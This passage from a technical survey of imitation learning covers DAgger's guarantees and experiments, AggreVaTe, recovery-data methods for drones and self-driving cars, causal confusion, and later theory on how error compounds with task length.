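A clone with an error rate of 0.001 on the expert's states has a bound of 1,440 in all three cases. On the wide road, it may fail to recover even though it could, because it hasn't learned the recovering action. Spencer and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which one state has a loss of 0 and every other state has a loss of 1. A clone trained without examples from the other states can have a total loss quadratic in H, even when a single correct action leads back to the zero-loss state. If getting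 back takes k correct actions, DAgger's bound is kHε. If there is no way back, every method they consider can reach H²ε.

DAgger's guarantee is therefore no better than the clone's beside the cliff, as Foster and colleagues and *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) also point out. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) shows that a variant of DAgger needs no more data than cloning, even without assuming that the learner can recover from mistakes.

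If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1 in any task, because an expert who takes over agrees with itself from then on. The guarantee is then always linear in H, but it covers only imitation, not performance on the task. For example, after a car goes over a cliff, the learner adds nothing more to the count if it holds the brake as the expert would.

### What else the theorem requires

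The bound is only useful if ε_N is small, so some policy of the chosen kind must fit the expert's labels on all the collected states. According to Bagnell, either the supervised problem becomes too hard and the training error is high, or one of the policies imitates the expert well. An engineer can therefore detect failure from the training error, which isn't possible with cloning.

The guarantee from Ross and colleagues also requires many rounds. With unlimited data in each round, it requires about uH, ignoring constants and logarithms. For the one-minute drive with u = 1, that is about 1,200 rounds, compared with about ten million for SMILe. With only a few runs per round, their basic proof requires a number of rounds that grows with u²H², although they expect a finer analysis to reduce this. Their experiments used 20 rounds, so in practice DAgger can work with far fewer rounds than the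 theorem requires.

The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. This holds for linear policies with a suitable loss but generally not for neural networks. Bagnell notes that the approach still works remarkably well in cases the proof doesn't cover, because many learning algorithms are stable enough in practice.

The theorem guarantees that at least one policy in the sequence is good, but it may not be the last one. The engineer has to find it by testing, or pick one of the N policies at random before each run, which gives the same guarantee on average. Many people just use the last policy, which Bagnell says is often good enough.

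### Three experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. In all three, the learner was a linear model, which is far simpler than a modern neural network.

Super Tux Kart is the racing game in which Bagnell's cloned policy kept leaving the road. The kart moved at a fixed speed on a track that floats in space, so the policy only had to steer. Its input was the screen shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, and it output a joystick position five times a second. Each round was one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Whenever the kart fell off, the game put it back in the middle of the track.

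More demonstration laps hadn't helped that clone because they were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. SMILe still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. Those 15 rounds come to about 15,000 labels, or 50 minutes of driving. The clone had just as many examples, so the difference came from the states in which the examples were collected. All of these tests used a single track, so they give little evidence of how the policy would do on a new one.

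The Super Mario Bros. experiment tested generalization more directly, with a random stage for each run. The expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the exact result of every action. The learner received only features of the recent screens and its own recent actions, and chose which of four buttons to press. Each round added 5,000 examples. Stages were about 4,250 units long, and the score was the average distance Mario covered before dying, finishing or running out of time.

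The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the demonstrations never showed Mario standing right next to one, and more demonstrations did not help. With DAgger, Mario got stuck in the early rounds, the expert labeled those states with actions that would free him, and later policies learned to escape. DAgger reached an average distance of 2,980 when the expert controlled Mario only in the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share of the decisions halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the occasional expert action freed Mario and so produced more varied data. When the expert's share fell by only a tenth each round, learning was much slower, and the expert was still making about 13.5% of the decisions in the twentieth round.

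DAgger was the best of the methods tested, but Mario still covered only about 70% of an average stage. Even with more labels, a linear rule based on the recent screens can't reproduce everything a planner does with full knowledge of the game.

The third task was to read handwritten words one letter at a time, from left to right, in a dataset of about 6,600 words and 52,000 characters. Each prediction could use the image of the current letter and the program's guess for the previous one. The dataset's correct labels served as the expert.

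| Training method | Characters read correctly |
|---|---|
| Each letter on its own | 82% |
| Previous letter as an input, always correct in training | 83.6% |
| DAgger, with the program's own guesses as inputs | 85.5% |

The cloning approach, in the second row, still did better than ignoring the previous letter. A wrong guess affects only a small part of the next input, and the image usually contains enough information to correct it. Compounding error therefore did little harm here, whereas in the games one mistake could change the whole screen.

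None of the three experiments varied the horizon H, so they don't test how cost grows with it. They show that labels on states the learner reaches can fix failures that more demonstrations don't.

### The price of an expert on call

The basic version of DAgger requires the expert to label every state the learner reaches, in every round. A planner or an answer key can easily label 100,000 states, but labeling that many is harder for a person.

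The expert's labels may also be worse. A driver normally turns the wheel, feels the car respond and adjusts. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues point out in *HG-DAgger* that the expert gets no such feedback when the learner does all the driving, because the car never carries out the expert's actions. If they share control and the car obeys the expert only at random moments, the controls seem to lag, and people respond by changing how they drive or overcorrecting. The learner then trains on behavior the expert would not show when driving alone. Kelly and colleagues instead let the expert take over completely whenever the car seems unsafe.

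Running an unfinished policy can also be dangerous. A fall in Super Tux Kart does no harm, but a real car driven by the second-round policy might go into a ditch. Raising β, the expert's share of control, makes training safer but moves the collected states back towards the expert's own. If β stays at 1, DAgger is just behavioral cloning. Kelly and colleagues doubt that a good compromise exists for every task.

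DAgger's benefits may not always outweigh these drawbacks. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) compared ordinary demonstrations with labels on the robot's own states, both in a grid world and on a physical robot. The labels could produce better policies with simple learners such as linear classifiers, but enough ordinary demonstrations could do about as well with more flexible learners, including deep networks. The 2011 results are therefore limited evidence about modern policies, since their learners were all linear.

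Spencer and colleagues explain that if a policy can represent the expert's rule exactly, enough data can drive its error towards zero, leaving nothing to compound. They argue that the learner needs an expert it can query during training when the policy can't represent the rule and the expert never visits some of the states the learner reaches. On seven standard control tasks, they found that clones trained on 25 demonstrations nearly always scored within the expert's range of variation. They concluded that those tasks were too easy to reveal the problem, and didn't take the result as evidence that robots in general are free of it.

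### AggreVaTe: counting the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe how this could fail on a cliff road. Once a car has gone over the edge, the expert steers straight ahead, which is easy to imitate. A policy that immediately drives off the cliff might therefore have a low error rate on the states it visits.

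Suppose the learner must choose between two imperfect policies for the one-minute drive. The first disagrees with the expert in 1% of decisions, and each disagreement adds 1 unit of cost. The second disagrees in only 0.1%, but its disagreements happen near the edge, where each adds 500 units. DAgger favors the second because it makes fewer mistakes, but by the sum used in the proof above, the second policy's extra cost is 1,200 × 0.001 × 500 = 600, compared with 1,200 × 0.01 × 1 = 12 for the first.

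Ross and Bagnell's method, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), trains on these costs directly. In each run, the current policy drives until a randomly chosen time step, the program tries some action there, and the expert drives from then on. The total cost from the trial action to the end of the run is one estimate of the cost-to-go Q. The program adds this estimate, along with the state, time and action, to the examples from all earlier rounds. One way to train the policy is to fit a function that predicts Q from the state, time and action, and then always choose the action with the lowest predicted Q.

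The guarantee has the form J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + Hε', plus terms that shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows. ε' is the average extra cost per decision of the best single policy on the collected states, assuming the expert takes over afterwards. The factor u does not appear because ε' already includes the cost of each mistake. If every available policy makes dangerous errors near the edge, ε' will be large.

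AggreVaTe's guarantee, like DAgger's, covers only the best policy in the sequence, and later policies can be much worse. Cheng and Boots (2017), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, construct a two-step task in which a policy is a single number x, used as the action at both steps. The first action takes the system to state 10x. The second should equal that state, and the cost is the squared difference, so x = 0 gives zero cost. Starting from x = 1, the system reaches state 10, and AggreVaTe changes x to 10. The next state is 100, and x becomes 55, the best fit to 10 and 100. The next state is 550, and x becomes 220. After three rounds of retraining, the cost has risen from 81 to about 3.9 million. If the multiplier is 0.5 instead of 10, x moves steadily towards 0. Cheng and Boots prove more generally that the policies converge if the states the learner reaches are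 not too sensitive to small changes in the policy, and show that regularization, which discourages large changes, can stabilize the other cases.

AggreVaTe also needs far more driving than DAgger. DAgger gets a label for every state in a run, or 1,200 from the one-minute drive, while AggreVaTe gets one cost estimate from a minute of driving. Someone must be able to measure the cost, and some of the actions tried will be bad. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger until the policy is reasonable, then using AggreVaTe only to refine it.

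The method can also fail if the expert is much better than any policy the learner could adopt. Ross and Bagnell give the example of two roads to the same place, a short one along a narrow ridge and a longer, safe one. The expert can drive the ridge safely, so the expert's cost-to-go for turning onto it is low, and AggreVaTe learns to turn that way. But none of the policies available to the learner can drive the ridge, so the car eventually falls off, even though some of those policies could have taken the long road safely.

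## From 2013: Deep networks in cars and drones

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger in video games, where a crash did no damage. Engineers working with real vehicles had to collect examples of recovery without wrecking the vehicle, and some did so without ever letting a partly trained policy control it. They also found failures that more demonstrations did not fix and sometimes made worse.

### A drone among trees

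In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012, published in 2013), Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues used DAgger to train a 420-gram quadrotor to fly between trees with a single cheap camera. The drone moved forward at a fixed height and speed, and about ten times a second the policy chose how fast to slide left or right. The policy was linear, like those of 2011. It used learned weights to sum measurements of edges, texture and apparent motion in the image, plus a few other inputs such as its own recent commands.

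Human pilots avoid trees early, so most of the demonstrations showed straight flight with trees off to the side. None showed the hard turn that a less accurate clone needs when a trunk is close and directly ahead.

From the second round on, the drone flew itself. The pilot watched its camera picture and moved a joystick to record the right command, but the joystick didn't control the drone. Because the drone didn't respond, the pilot often turned too far, and training on exaggerated turns can quickly make a policy worse. The team therefore drew a line on the picture that slid left or right with the joystick to show roughly where the command would take the drone. The pilot also reacted late when the drone swerved unexpectedly, so the team allowed labeling after the flight, from a replay at a third of the speed.

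The pilot could take over or force a landing to keep the drone from crashing. The dataset therefore lacks some of the states DAgger requires. The team argued that DAgger's guarantee still holds if some policy can stay inside the region the pilot considers safe.

The drone first flew indoors among plastic trees at 0.35 metres per second, and after three rounds the pilot no longer had to intervene. The team then trained and tested separate policies in two outdoor areas.

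| | Park | Dense forest |
|---|---|---|
| Tree density | 1 per 12 × 12 m | 1 per 3 × 3 m |
| Speed | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Training flights, three rounds | 1 km | 1.2 km |
| Further test flights | 800 m | 400 m |
| Distance per failure, all causes | about 50 m | about 40 m |
| Distance per failure, leaving out narrow view, branches and leaves | about 120 m | about 120 m |
| Human pilot, all causes | over 220 m, no failure | about 80 m per failure |

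In the park, 31.7% of the failures involved branches, leaves and other things hard to make out in a 320 by 240 pixel picture. Another 29.3% came from the camera's narrow view. Typically the drone turned to avoid one tree, a second tree came into view, and the drone turned back and hit the first one sideways. More labels can't fix this, because once the first tree is out of the picture, the right action can differ between flights even when the picture is the same. Only a wider view or some memory of recent pictures would distinguish these cases.

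The drone sometimes flew into large trees in plain view after the first round, but rarely did by the third. DAgger is meant to produce this improvement. However, the third policy also had more training data than the first, and the team didn't report results for a behavioral clone trained on an equal amount of piloted flight. The averages are also based on few failures. At 50 metres per failure, 800 metres of test flight contains about 16, and the forest test would contain about ten.

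### Recovery examples from the expert's own driving

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chip maker NVIDIA reused Pomerleau's idea of shifted images. They had far more data, about 72 hours of driving recorded mostly in New Jersey, and used a deep convolutional network, the type that had by then transformed image recognition. Their network had about 250,000 adjustable parameters and turned the picture from one front camera into a steering command.

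The recording car had three cameras behind the windshield. According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a retrospective on the project, the left and right cameras recorded what the center camera would have shown if the car had been further to one side of the lane. Software simulated other displacements, and all rotations, by warping the nearest camera's picture as if everything below the horizon were flat ground and everything above it were infinitely far away. This distorted cars, poles and buildings, but the team found that the distortion did little harm in training. The label for each altered view was the steering that would return the car to the right position and direction within two seconds.

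On a typical drive between two New Jersey towns, the network steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulated tests, the driver took over about once every five minutes. The car also drove 10 miles on a divided highway without a takeover. Bojarski and colleagues wrote that without recovery examples a car would slowly drift off the road, but they gave no results for a network trained without them.

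Like Pomerleau's method, this one depends on geometry that holds for steering within a lane. A side camera can't show what would have happened if the car had been going too fast behind a braking truck.

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) avoided warping pictures by giving the network a top-down drawing of the scene. A separate perception system supplied the positions of other vehicles, which appeared as boxes on a map. The map also showed traffic lights, the planned route and the car's recent path. The network predicted where the car should be over the next two seconds, and a controller turned this into steering and acceleration. The training data came from about 60 days of continuous human driving at Waymo, the self-driving company. Even so, the version trained by behavioral cloning would get stuck behind or hit a car parked on a narrow street.

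The team made recovery examples in four steps.

1. The program takes a recorded stretch of driving and keeps its start and end.
2. It moves the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction and turns the car there by up to 60 degrees.
3. It fits a smooth path through the three points and discards paths that bend too sharply to drive.
4. It redraws the scene from the displaced position. The second half of the new path, which leads back to the original one, becomes the label.

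These examples counted a tenth as much as real ones, so that the network would not learn to drive erratically.

Some of the altered paths run off the road or into other vehicles. The team kept them and added penalties to the training objective. For each future moment, the network predicts the probability that its car will occupy each square of a fine grid. The collision penalty is the average, over all squares, of that probability multiplied by 1 if another object is in the square and by 0 otherwise. A similar penalty applies to squares off the road. The real recordings contain no crashes, so without the altered paths the collision penalty would be close to zero once the network had learned to predict roughly the recorded path. In the full version, the team also dropped the imitation part of the objective for a random half of the examples and trained the network on only the penalties and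 some auxiliary predictions.

Bansal and colleagues tested five versions in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation.

| Version | Hit the parked car | Recovered from an off-center start |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | about half the time | never |
| With altered paths | about half | at least half the time |
| With altered paths and penalties | about half | at least half |
| The same, with imitation at half weight | about half | always |
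| The same, with imitation off for half the examples | 10% | always |

The altered paths worked as intended. Every version trained on them recovered at least from the slower starts, while cloning alone never recovered. The car learned to pass a parked vehicle only when training also included the penalties and put less weight on imitation. The full version drove much better than plain cloning, even though its prediction error on recorded driving was larger. However, when it came up fast behind a slow car, it sometimes tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road.

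This approach needs a scene that software can redraw accurately, and someone must specify in advance which outcomes are bad. *ELLIPSE* (2026) applies only the redrawing step to robots on staircases. It merges neighboring laser scans into a dense map, computes what the scanner would have measured from a slightly displaced position, and labels that view with the recorded path ahead.

The third method creates real displacements instead of calculated ones. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the controls while the expert performs the task. The expert has to correct the resulting errors, and the program records the expert's intended action in each disturbed state, without the noise.

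The noise is hard to choose. Too little produces few recoveries, and the wrong kind produces recoveries from errors the clone would never make. DART first trains a clone on a few demonstrations, then compares its actions with the expert's on demonstrations it wasn't trained on. It gives the noise the same pattern as the clone's errors. If the clone's steering is usually off by 2 degrees and its throttle is nearly right, the noise goes mostly into the steering. A clone makes larger errors when it acts for itself, so the engineer can also scale the noise up. Tripling its variance would raise the typical disturbance from 2 degrees to about 3.5.

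Laskey and colleagues did not test DART on cars. On four simulated walking and running tasks, it did as well as DAgger. On the hardest, a humanoid, the noise lowered the expert's score during data collection by only 5%, while the half-trained policies that DAgger ran scored over 80% below the expert. They also had four people teach a real robot to push objects aside and reach a bottle in a cupboard, with 40 demonstrations per method. Policies trained by ordinary behavioral cloning succeeded 49% of the time. Those trained with the noise variance tripled succeeded 79% of the time, and those trained with six times the variance succeeded 72% of the time.

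The lower figure may mean that the stronger noise was too much for the human teachers. In their analysis of DART, Laskey and colleagues assume that people correct the disturbance but otherwise act as they normally would, and they acknowledge that this may not be true. On a road, safety also limits the noise, because it makes the car swerve.

### A person ready to take over

Unlike these methods, which sample errors an engineer expects, DAgger samples the errors the policy actually makes. Human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the takeover method of Kelly and colleagues, does too, but without asking a person to label states while the policy drives. The expert watches the policy drive, takes over when the car seems to be getting into danger, brings it back to safety and returns control. The program records labels only during these recoveries, adds them to the earlier data and retrains the policy.

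This suits physical vehicles because the person steers without interruption and gets normal feedback from the car, and because the recovery begins before a crash. Kelly and colleagues warn that it doesn't suit tasks where people can't recognize danger and react in time.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary vehicles about 30 metres apart. They trained a policy by behavioral cloning on 10,000 labels, then improved it in three ways, each with five rounds of up to 2,000 further labels. In the tests with a real car, the obstacles were simulated and a safety driver monitored the driving. Over roughly a kilometre of driving per method, the policy trained by cloning alone left the road six times and had one collision. The DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. They caution that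 this is too little driving to establish a difference.

Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to estimate when the policy is unsafe. The policy is an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task, and they measured how much the networks disagreed each time the expert took over. They then set a disagreement threshold using the measurements from later takeovers. In simulation, runs that started in states below the threshold had 12 times fewer collisions per metre than runs that started above it.

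Recording only takeovers biases the data, however. Suppose the expert lets a car drift 60 centimetres to the right of the lane's centre before taking over. The recording begins there, and the car passes back through 50, 40 and 30 centimetres already pointing left. The dataset has no label for a car that is 40 centimetres out and still pointing right, where a small correction would have made the takeover unnecessary. A policy trained this way may learn to recover at the edge of the lane without learning to stay near the centre. Which states get recorded also depends on the expert, because a nervous driver takes over earlier than a relaxed one. DAgger's guarantee assumes labels for all the states the learner reaches, so it doesn't automatically apply here.

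### Cars that stop and never restart

If drift were the only problem, more driving data should not make a clone worse. Codevilla, López and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019). Their expert was a program with access to the position of every car and pedestrian. The clone was a deep network that received a camera image, the car's speed and a route command such as "turn left". In their benchmark, NoCrash, a run fails if the car has a significant collision or doesn't reach its goal in time.

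| Traffic | Successful runs, training town | Successful runs, new town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

These results used 10 hours of demonstrations. When Codevilla and colleagues compared clones trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours, the 10-hour clone did best in most conditions, including dense traffic and the new town. They attribute this to a lack of variety in the data. Additional hours in the same town mostly repeated the same few situations, and the clone overfitted to them. It even reacted better to vehicles of common models and colors than to rare ones.

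Changing only the random starting point of training, with the same data and settings, also changed the success rate in traffic by up to 42%. The comparison of data sizes averaged four training runs per size, so the exact ranking is less certain than the finding that ten times more data brought little or no benefit.

As the data grew, cars more often failed to start again after stopping, for example at a red light. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. They counted a run as an inertia failure if the car stood still with no throttle for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out.

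A wait at a traffic light shows why a clone can learn this. If the expert waits 30 seconds and makes 20 decisions a second, the recording contains about 600 decisions at zero speed. In all but one of them, the right action is to stay still. The rule "if the speed is zero, don't accelerate" ignores the light but is wrong in only one of the 600 decisions, or 0.17%. When a clone that follows this rule drives, it stays stopped once it stops, because the rule applies whenever the speed is zero.

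The stopped car's rule is already wrong in a familiar place, whereas the drifting car fails because it has reached a place the expert never visited. The error barely affects test results on recorded data because the decision that exposes it is so rare, and further recordings contain that decision in about the same proportion. Covariate shift comes afterwards, when the car is still standing at the light 20 seconds after it turned green. The expert is hardly ever in that state, so the clone has few examples that would get it moving.

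Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This encourages the network to use visible cues such as traffic lights and clear road. In the new town, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but hardly changed in regular traffic. Some cars still failed to restart.

### Copying the brake light

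The inertia problem is an example of *causal confusion*, in which a clone bases its actions on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. De Haan and colleagues studied the general problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), and the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) retells their best-known example. A car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone whose camera image includes the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on and still have a low training error, because the light is on for nearly all of every stop. A clone that can't see the dashboard has to use the road ahead, so it drives better despite having less information.

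As with the traffic light, the mistaken rule fails on one rare kind of recorded moment, when a pedestrian steps out and the brake light is still off. In the recordings, that moment ends almost at once because the expert brakes and the light comes on. When the clone drives, it doesn't brake, so the light stays off while the pedestrian gets closer. The mistaken rule therefore causes covariate shift, because a combination that was very rare in training now fills the rest of the run, although the right action for it hasn't changed.

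A record of the car's own movements can mislead a clone in the same way as the dashboard light. Bansal and colleagues explain that a network given its recent path may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. The expert has always begun to slow in the training examples, but no expert begins the slowdown when the network is driving, so the car never stops. Bansal and colleagues hid the past path in half of the training examples, which forced the network to rely on other cues.

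More demonstrations of the usual kind don't separate the cause from the symptom, because the two occur together in all of them. According to Codevilla and colleagues, separating them requires either an explicit causal model or demonstrations in the states the learner reaches. DAgger provides such demonstrations. When the clone fails to brake, the expert labels successive views "brake" while the light is off, so the light no longer reliably predicts braking. De Haan and colleagues tried to identify the true causes of the expert's actions. They found evidence of the problem in realistic imitation tasks but tested their solution only in simpler, synthetic ones.

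Researchers are still working on this problem. *GABRIL* (2025) records where a human expert looks and uses this in training to direct the network to the relevant parts of the image. Its tests include Atari games that display the previous action on the screen, which misleads ordinary clones considerably. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. If the clone's inputs don't include the hazard, it can't learn when to brake, even from perfect labels.

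### Practice in simulation

A policy can also train on its own mistakes without human labels by practicing in a simulator. In this approach, called reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, a program runs the current policy, scores the result for collisions, leaving the road and progress towards the goal, and adjusts the policy to make better-scoring actions more likely. As in DAgger, the policy trains on the states it reaches itself. The score also reveals failures that a comparison with recordings misses, such as a car that never restarts and so makes no progress, even though its actions match 599 out of 600 recorded decisions.

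In 2016, NVIDIA's team ran its network in closed loop on warped video, and in 2018 Bansal and colleagues at Waymo did the same on redrawn scenes, but both teams used these runs only for testing, not training. The Waymo team expected that highly interactive situations such as merging would require training in simulation, possibly with reinforcement learning.

Codevilla and colleagues provide an early measurement of the benefit. On CARLA's original benchmark, in a new town with new weather and some traffic, an earlier clone reached its goal in 42% of runs, while CIRL, which combines imitation with reinforcement learning in the simulator, did so in 62%. In the training town the two were about equal, at 83% and 82%. These figures don't measure safety, because the benchmark counted a run as successful even if the car hit something on the way. Codevilla and colleagues' own clone, with a deeper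 network and the speed-prediction task, reached 90% in the new town without any practice.

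## 2020–2024: How much of the growth with task length can be avoided

The H²ε bound treats the clone's per-step error, ε, as given, so it doesn't show how small ε becomes with a given number of demonstrations, or whether another method could use them better. Ross and Bagnell's example, in which a clone does as badly as the bound allows, doesn't answer these questions because cloning would master that task after a single demonstration, as Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020). From 2020, theorists asked instead how much worse than the expert a learner must be after n demonstrations, and how that gap grows with the horizon H.

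### States that no demonstration reached

Rajaraman and colleagues study small worlds with S states, where the right action in a state may differ from one time step to the next. The expert is deterministic, so in the same state at the same step it always does the same thing. The clone copies the expert wherever the demonstrations contain an answer and guesses everywhere else. Its expected extra cost is at most about

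S·H²/n.

The S in this formula comes from states that the demonstrations miss. The demonstrations almost certainly include the common states, and the clone will hardly ever meet the very rare ones. The states that cause the most errors are those the expert reaches in about one run out of n, because n demonstrations miss such a state more than a third of the time. With S states, the chance of arriving at a missing one is at most about S/n at each step, so the chance of having reached one by step t is at most about St/n. If a wrong guess adds one unit of loss at every later step, the total over all H steps is of order S·H²/n. With 10 states, 100 decisions and 10,000 demonstrations, that is about 10 units out of a possible 100.

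In the worst case, no learner can improve on this, even if it can query the expert. After n runs of interactive training like DAgger's, the learner still hasn't visited some states. It doesn't know what the expert would do there or where each action leads, and in the worst case it can't recover from a wrong guess. This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee of uHε, since the recoverability u can be as large as H.

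Knowing where actions lead does help, because a learner with an accurate simulator can plan a way back from an unfamiliar state to states the expert usually visits. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm, MIMIC-MD, copies the expert in every recorded state. In other states, it chooses actions that keep its overall distribution of states as close as possible to the expert's. This reduces the performance gap with the expert to about S·H^(3/2)/n, or 1 unit instead of 10 in the example above.

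Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, proved that no method can in general beat H^(3/2) growth in worlds with three or more states. They compare the planning involved to a driver getting back onto the road, which requires knowing how the car responds. They also proved that, in worlds with three states and a reward only at the end, the growth can disappear if the learner also knows that the expert's policy is the best possible.

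### Three regimes of covariate shift

The worst cases above treat states as unrelated to one another, but a neural network applies what it learned from one view to similar views. Spencer and colleagues therefore classify problems by whether any policy the learner can represent matches the expert, and whether the expert visits all the states that the clone reaches. They assume unlimited data and illustrate the resulting regimes with a drone in a forest (the flight details below are invented).

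| Regime | Condition | Drone example | Extra cost of cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | An available policy matches the expert | The network can reproduce every turn the pilot makes | None |
| Goldilocks | No available policy matches, but the clone visits no state more than C times as often as the expert | The network is too simple, but the pilot sometimes passes close to a trunk and swerves | At most CuHε, or H²ε if that is smaller |
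| Hard | No available policy matches, and the expert never visits some of the clone's states | The network is too simple, and the pilot always turns early | Up to H²ε |

Suppose the clone spends 5% of its time within a metre of a trunk, the pilot spends 0.5%, and no other state has a larger ratio, so C is 10. With ε = 0.001, u = 1 and 1,200 decisions, the extra cost is at most 12 units, compared with a bound of 1,440 in the hard regime.

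Spencer and colleagues show how to remove the factor C in the Goldilocks regime without asking the expert anything more. Their method, ALICE, runs the current policy in a simulator and estimates how much more often the policy visits each recorded state than the expert did. The next round of training weights the examples by this estimate, so the views close to a trunk would count ten times as much. With accurate weights, the extra cost is at most uHε, where ε is now the weighted error.

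Spencer and colleagues use the same scheme to classify the braking failures that de Haan and colleagues attributed to causal confusion. The clone in those experiments could observe everything that determined the expert's action, so Spencer and colleagues argue that enough varied data and a flexible enough policy would have prevented the failures.

Spencer and colleagues use this classification to argue that common benchmarks are too easy. The experts in those benchmarks are usually neural networks trained by trial and error, and a clone can match them if it receives the same inputs and uses a large enough network. On Walker2d, a simulated walking task, the clone scored 5,349 and the expert 5,496, which left little for ALICE to improve. Spencer and colleagues also repeated experiments in which others had reported poor cloning, and got reasonable results with better optimization and different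 networks. They want benchmarks in which the expert and the learner have different kinds of policy, and in which researchers measure how much the two disagree in the states the learner reaches.

### Counting runs instead of decisions

In 2024, Foster and colleagues revisited the easy regime with limited data. Let Π be the set of policies the learner can choose from, and |Π| its size. The usual argument was that training on n demonstrations reduces the per-step error to about log|Π|/n, and substituting this for ε in H²ε gives an extra cost of about H²·log|Π|/n.

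Each step of the older argument is tight on its own, but together the steps can make the bound loose by a factor of H. An average error of 1% over runs of 100 decisions could mean one wrong decision in every run, or 100 wrong decisions in one run out of 100. The older argument has to allow for the first case, but a policy that goes wrong in every run contradicts every demonstration, so training would easily rule it out.

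To see how this removes the factor in a simple case, suppose all the policies in Π are deterministic and one of them matches the expert exactly.

1. Take a policy that would disagree with the expert at least once in a fraction p of the expert's runs. It agrees with all n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^n.
2. The chance that any policy this bad survives is at most |Π| × (1 − p)^n. If log|Π| = 10, there are about 22,000 policies. With 1,000 demonstrations and p = 2%, the chance is about 1 in 27,000. The learner's choice therefore almost certainly deviates in fewer than 2% of the expert's runs.
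3. The same percentage applies when the clone acts for itself because, as in the proof of the quadratic bound, the two runs are identical until the first disagreement.
4. A run with no disagreement has no extra cost. A run with one adds at most R, the largest total cost a run can have. The expected extra cost is therefore at most R times the chance of any disagreement.

The task length H doesn't appear in the first three steps because each demonstration counts as one test of whether a policy ever deviates, whether the run lasts 10 decisions or 10,000. Covariate shift can still make everything after the first deviation go wrong, and step 4 assumes that it does.

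Real networks output probabilities and rarely fit their data perfectly, so Foster and colleagues use *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability a policy gave the expert's action. If a policy gave two successive expert actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the losses add up to −log 0.72, where 0.72 is the probability that it would have made both choices. The environment's randomness multiplies the probability of a recorded run by the same factor for every policy, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Minimizing the total log loss therefore selects the policy under which the complete recorded runs are most probable.

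Statisticians already had guarantees for this kind of estimate. They limit the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how differently two policies spread probability over possible runs, which is zero if the two give every run the same probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between clone and expert is at most 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n. For a deterministic expert, the chance of any disagreement in a run is at most four times this distance. Foster and colleagues' guarantee, written here in terms of cost, is

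J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

If each decision can add up to 1 to the total cost, then R = H and the extra cost grows linearly with task length. If the total is capped at 1, for example because a run either succeeds or fails, then R = 1 and the extra cost doesn't grow with H.

The table compares the rates for H = 100, n = 1,000 and log|Π| = 10, with constants dropped and a maximum cost of 100. In the rows with separate parameters, log|Π| is 10 for each time step.

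| Method and setting | Extra cost grows as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, older argument | H²·log\|Π\|/n | 100 |
| Cloning with log loss | H·log\|Π\|/n | 1 |
| DAgger, u = 1 | uH·log\|Π\|/n | 1 |
| Cloning with log loss, separate parameters for each step | H²·log\|Π_h\|/n | 100 |
| DAgger, u = 1, separate parameters for each step | uH·log\|Π_h\|/n | 1 |
| Cloning with log loss, random expert, worst case | H·√(log\|Π\|/n) | 10 |

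With the constants restored and δ = 5%, the new guarantee for cloning is about 11 units instead of 1. That is still informative, unlike a bound of 100 out of 100, which rules nothing out.

### What the guarantee requires

Π must contain the expert's policy, a condition called *realizability*. Otherwise, the comparison with the demonstrations may rule out every policy in Π, and step 2 fails.

The policy must also use the same parameters at every time step, as it does when one network processes every camera image. If each of 100 steps has its own rule, the learner must find 100 rules, log|Π| grows in proportion to H, and the quadratic growth returns. The result therefore doesn't contradict that of Rajaraman and colleagues, whose learner may need to take a different action in the same state at each step. With separate rules, DAgger can reduce the growth from H² to uH. But nearly all practical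 imitation learning shares parameters, and Foster and colleagues consider their result for that case more relevant.

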